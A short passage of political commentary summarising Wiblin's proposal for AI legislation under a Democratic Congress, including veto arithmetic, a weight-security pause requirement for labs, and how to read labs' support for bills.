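None of this will be easy to pass. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it would need. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees a better chance for narrower measures, such as requiring labs to stop training more powerful models until they have secured their model weights against Chinese theft. That requirement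 would apply whether or not the AI itself was dangerous.

The likely veto also makes a lab's support for strict legislation weaker evidence, since a lab that is unwilling to pause can endorse a bill it expects to fail. Outsiders will learn more from its lobbying once a bill that could stop its training is close to becoming law.
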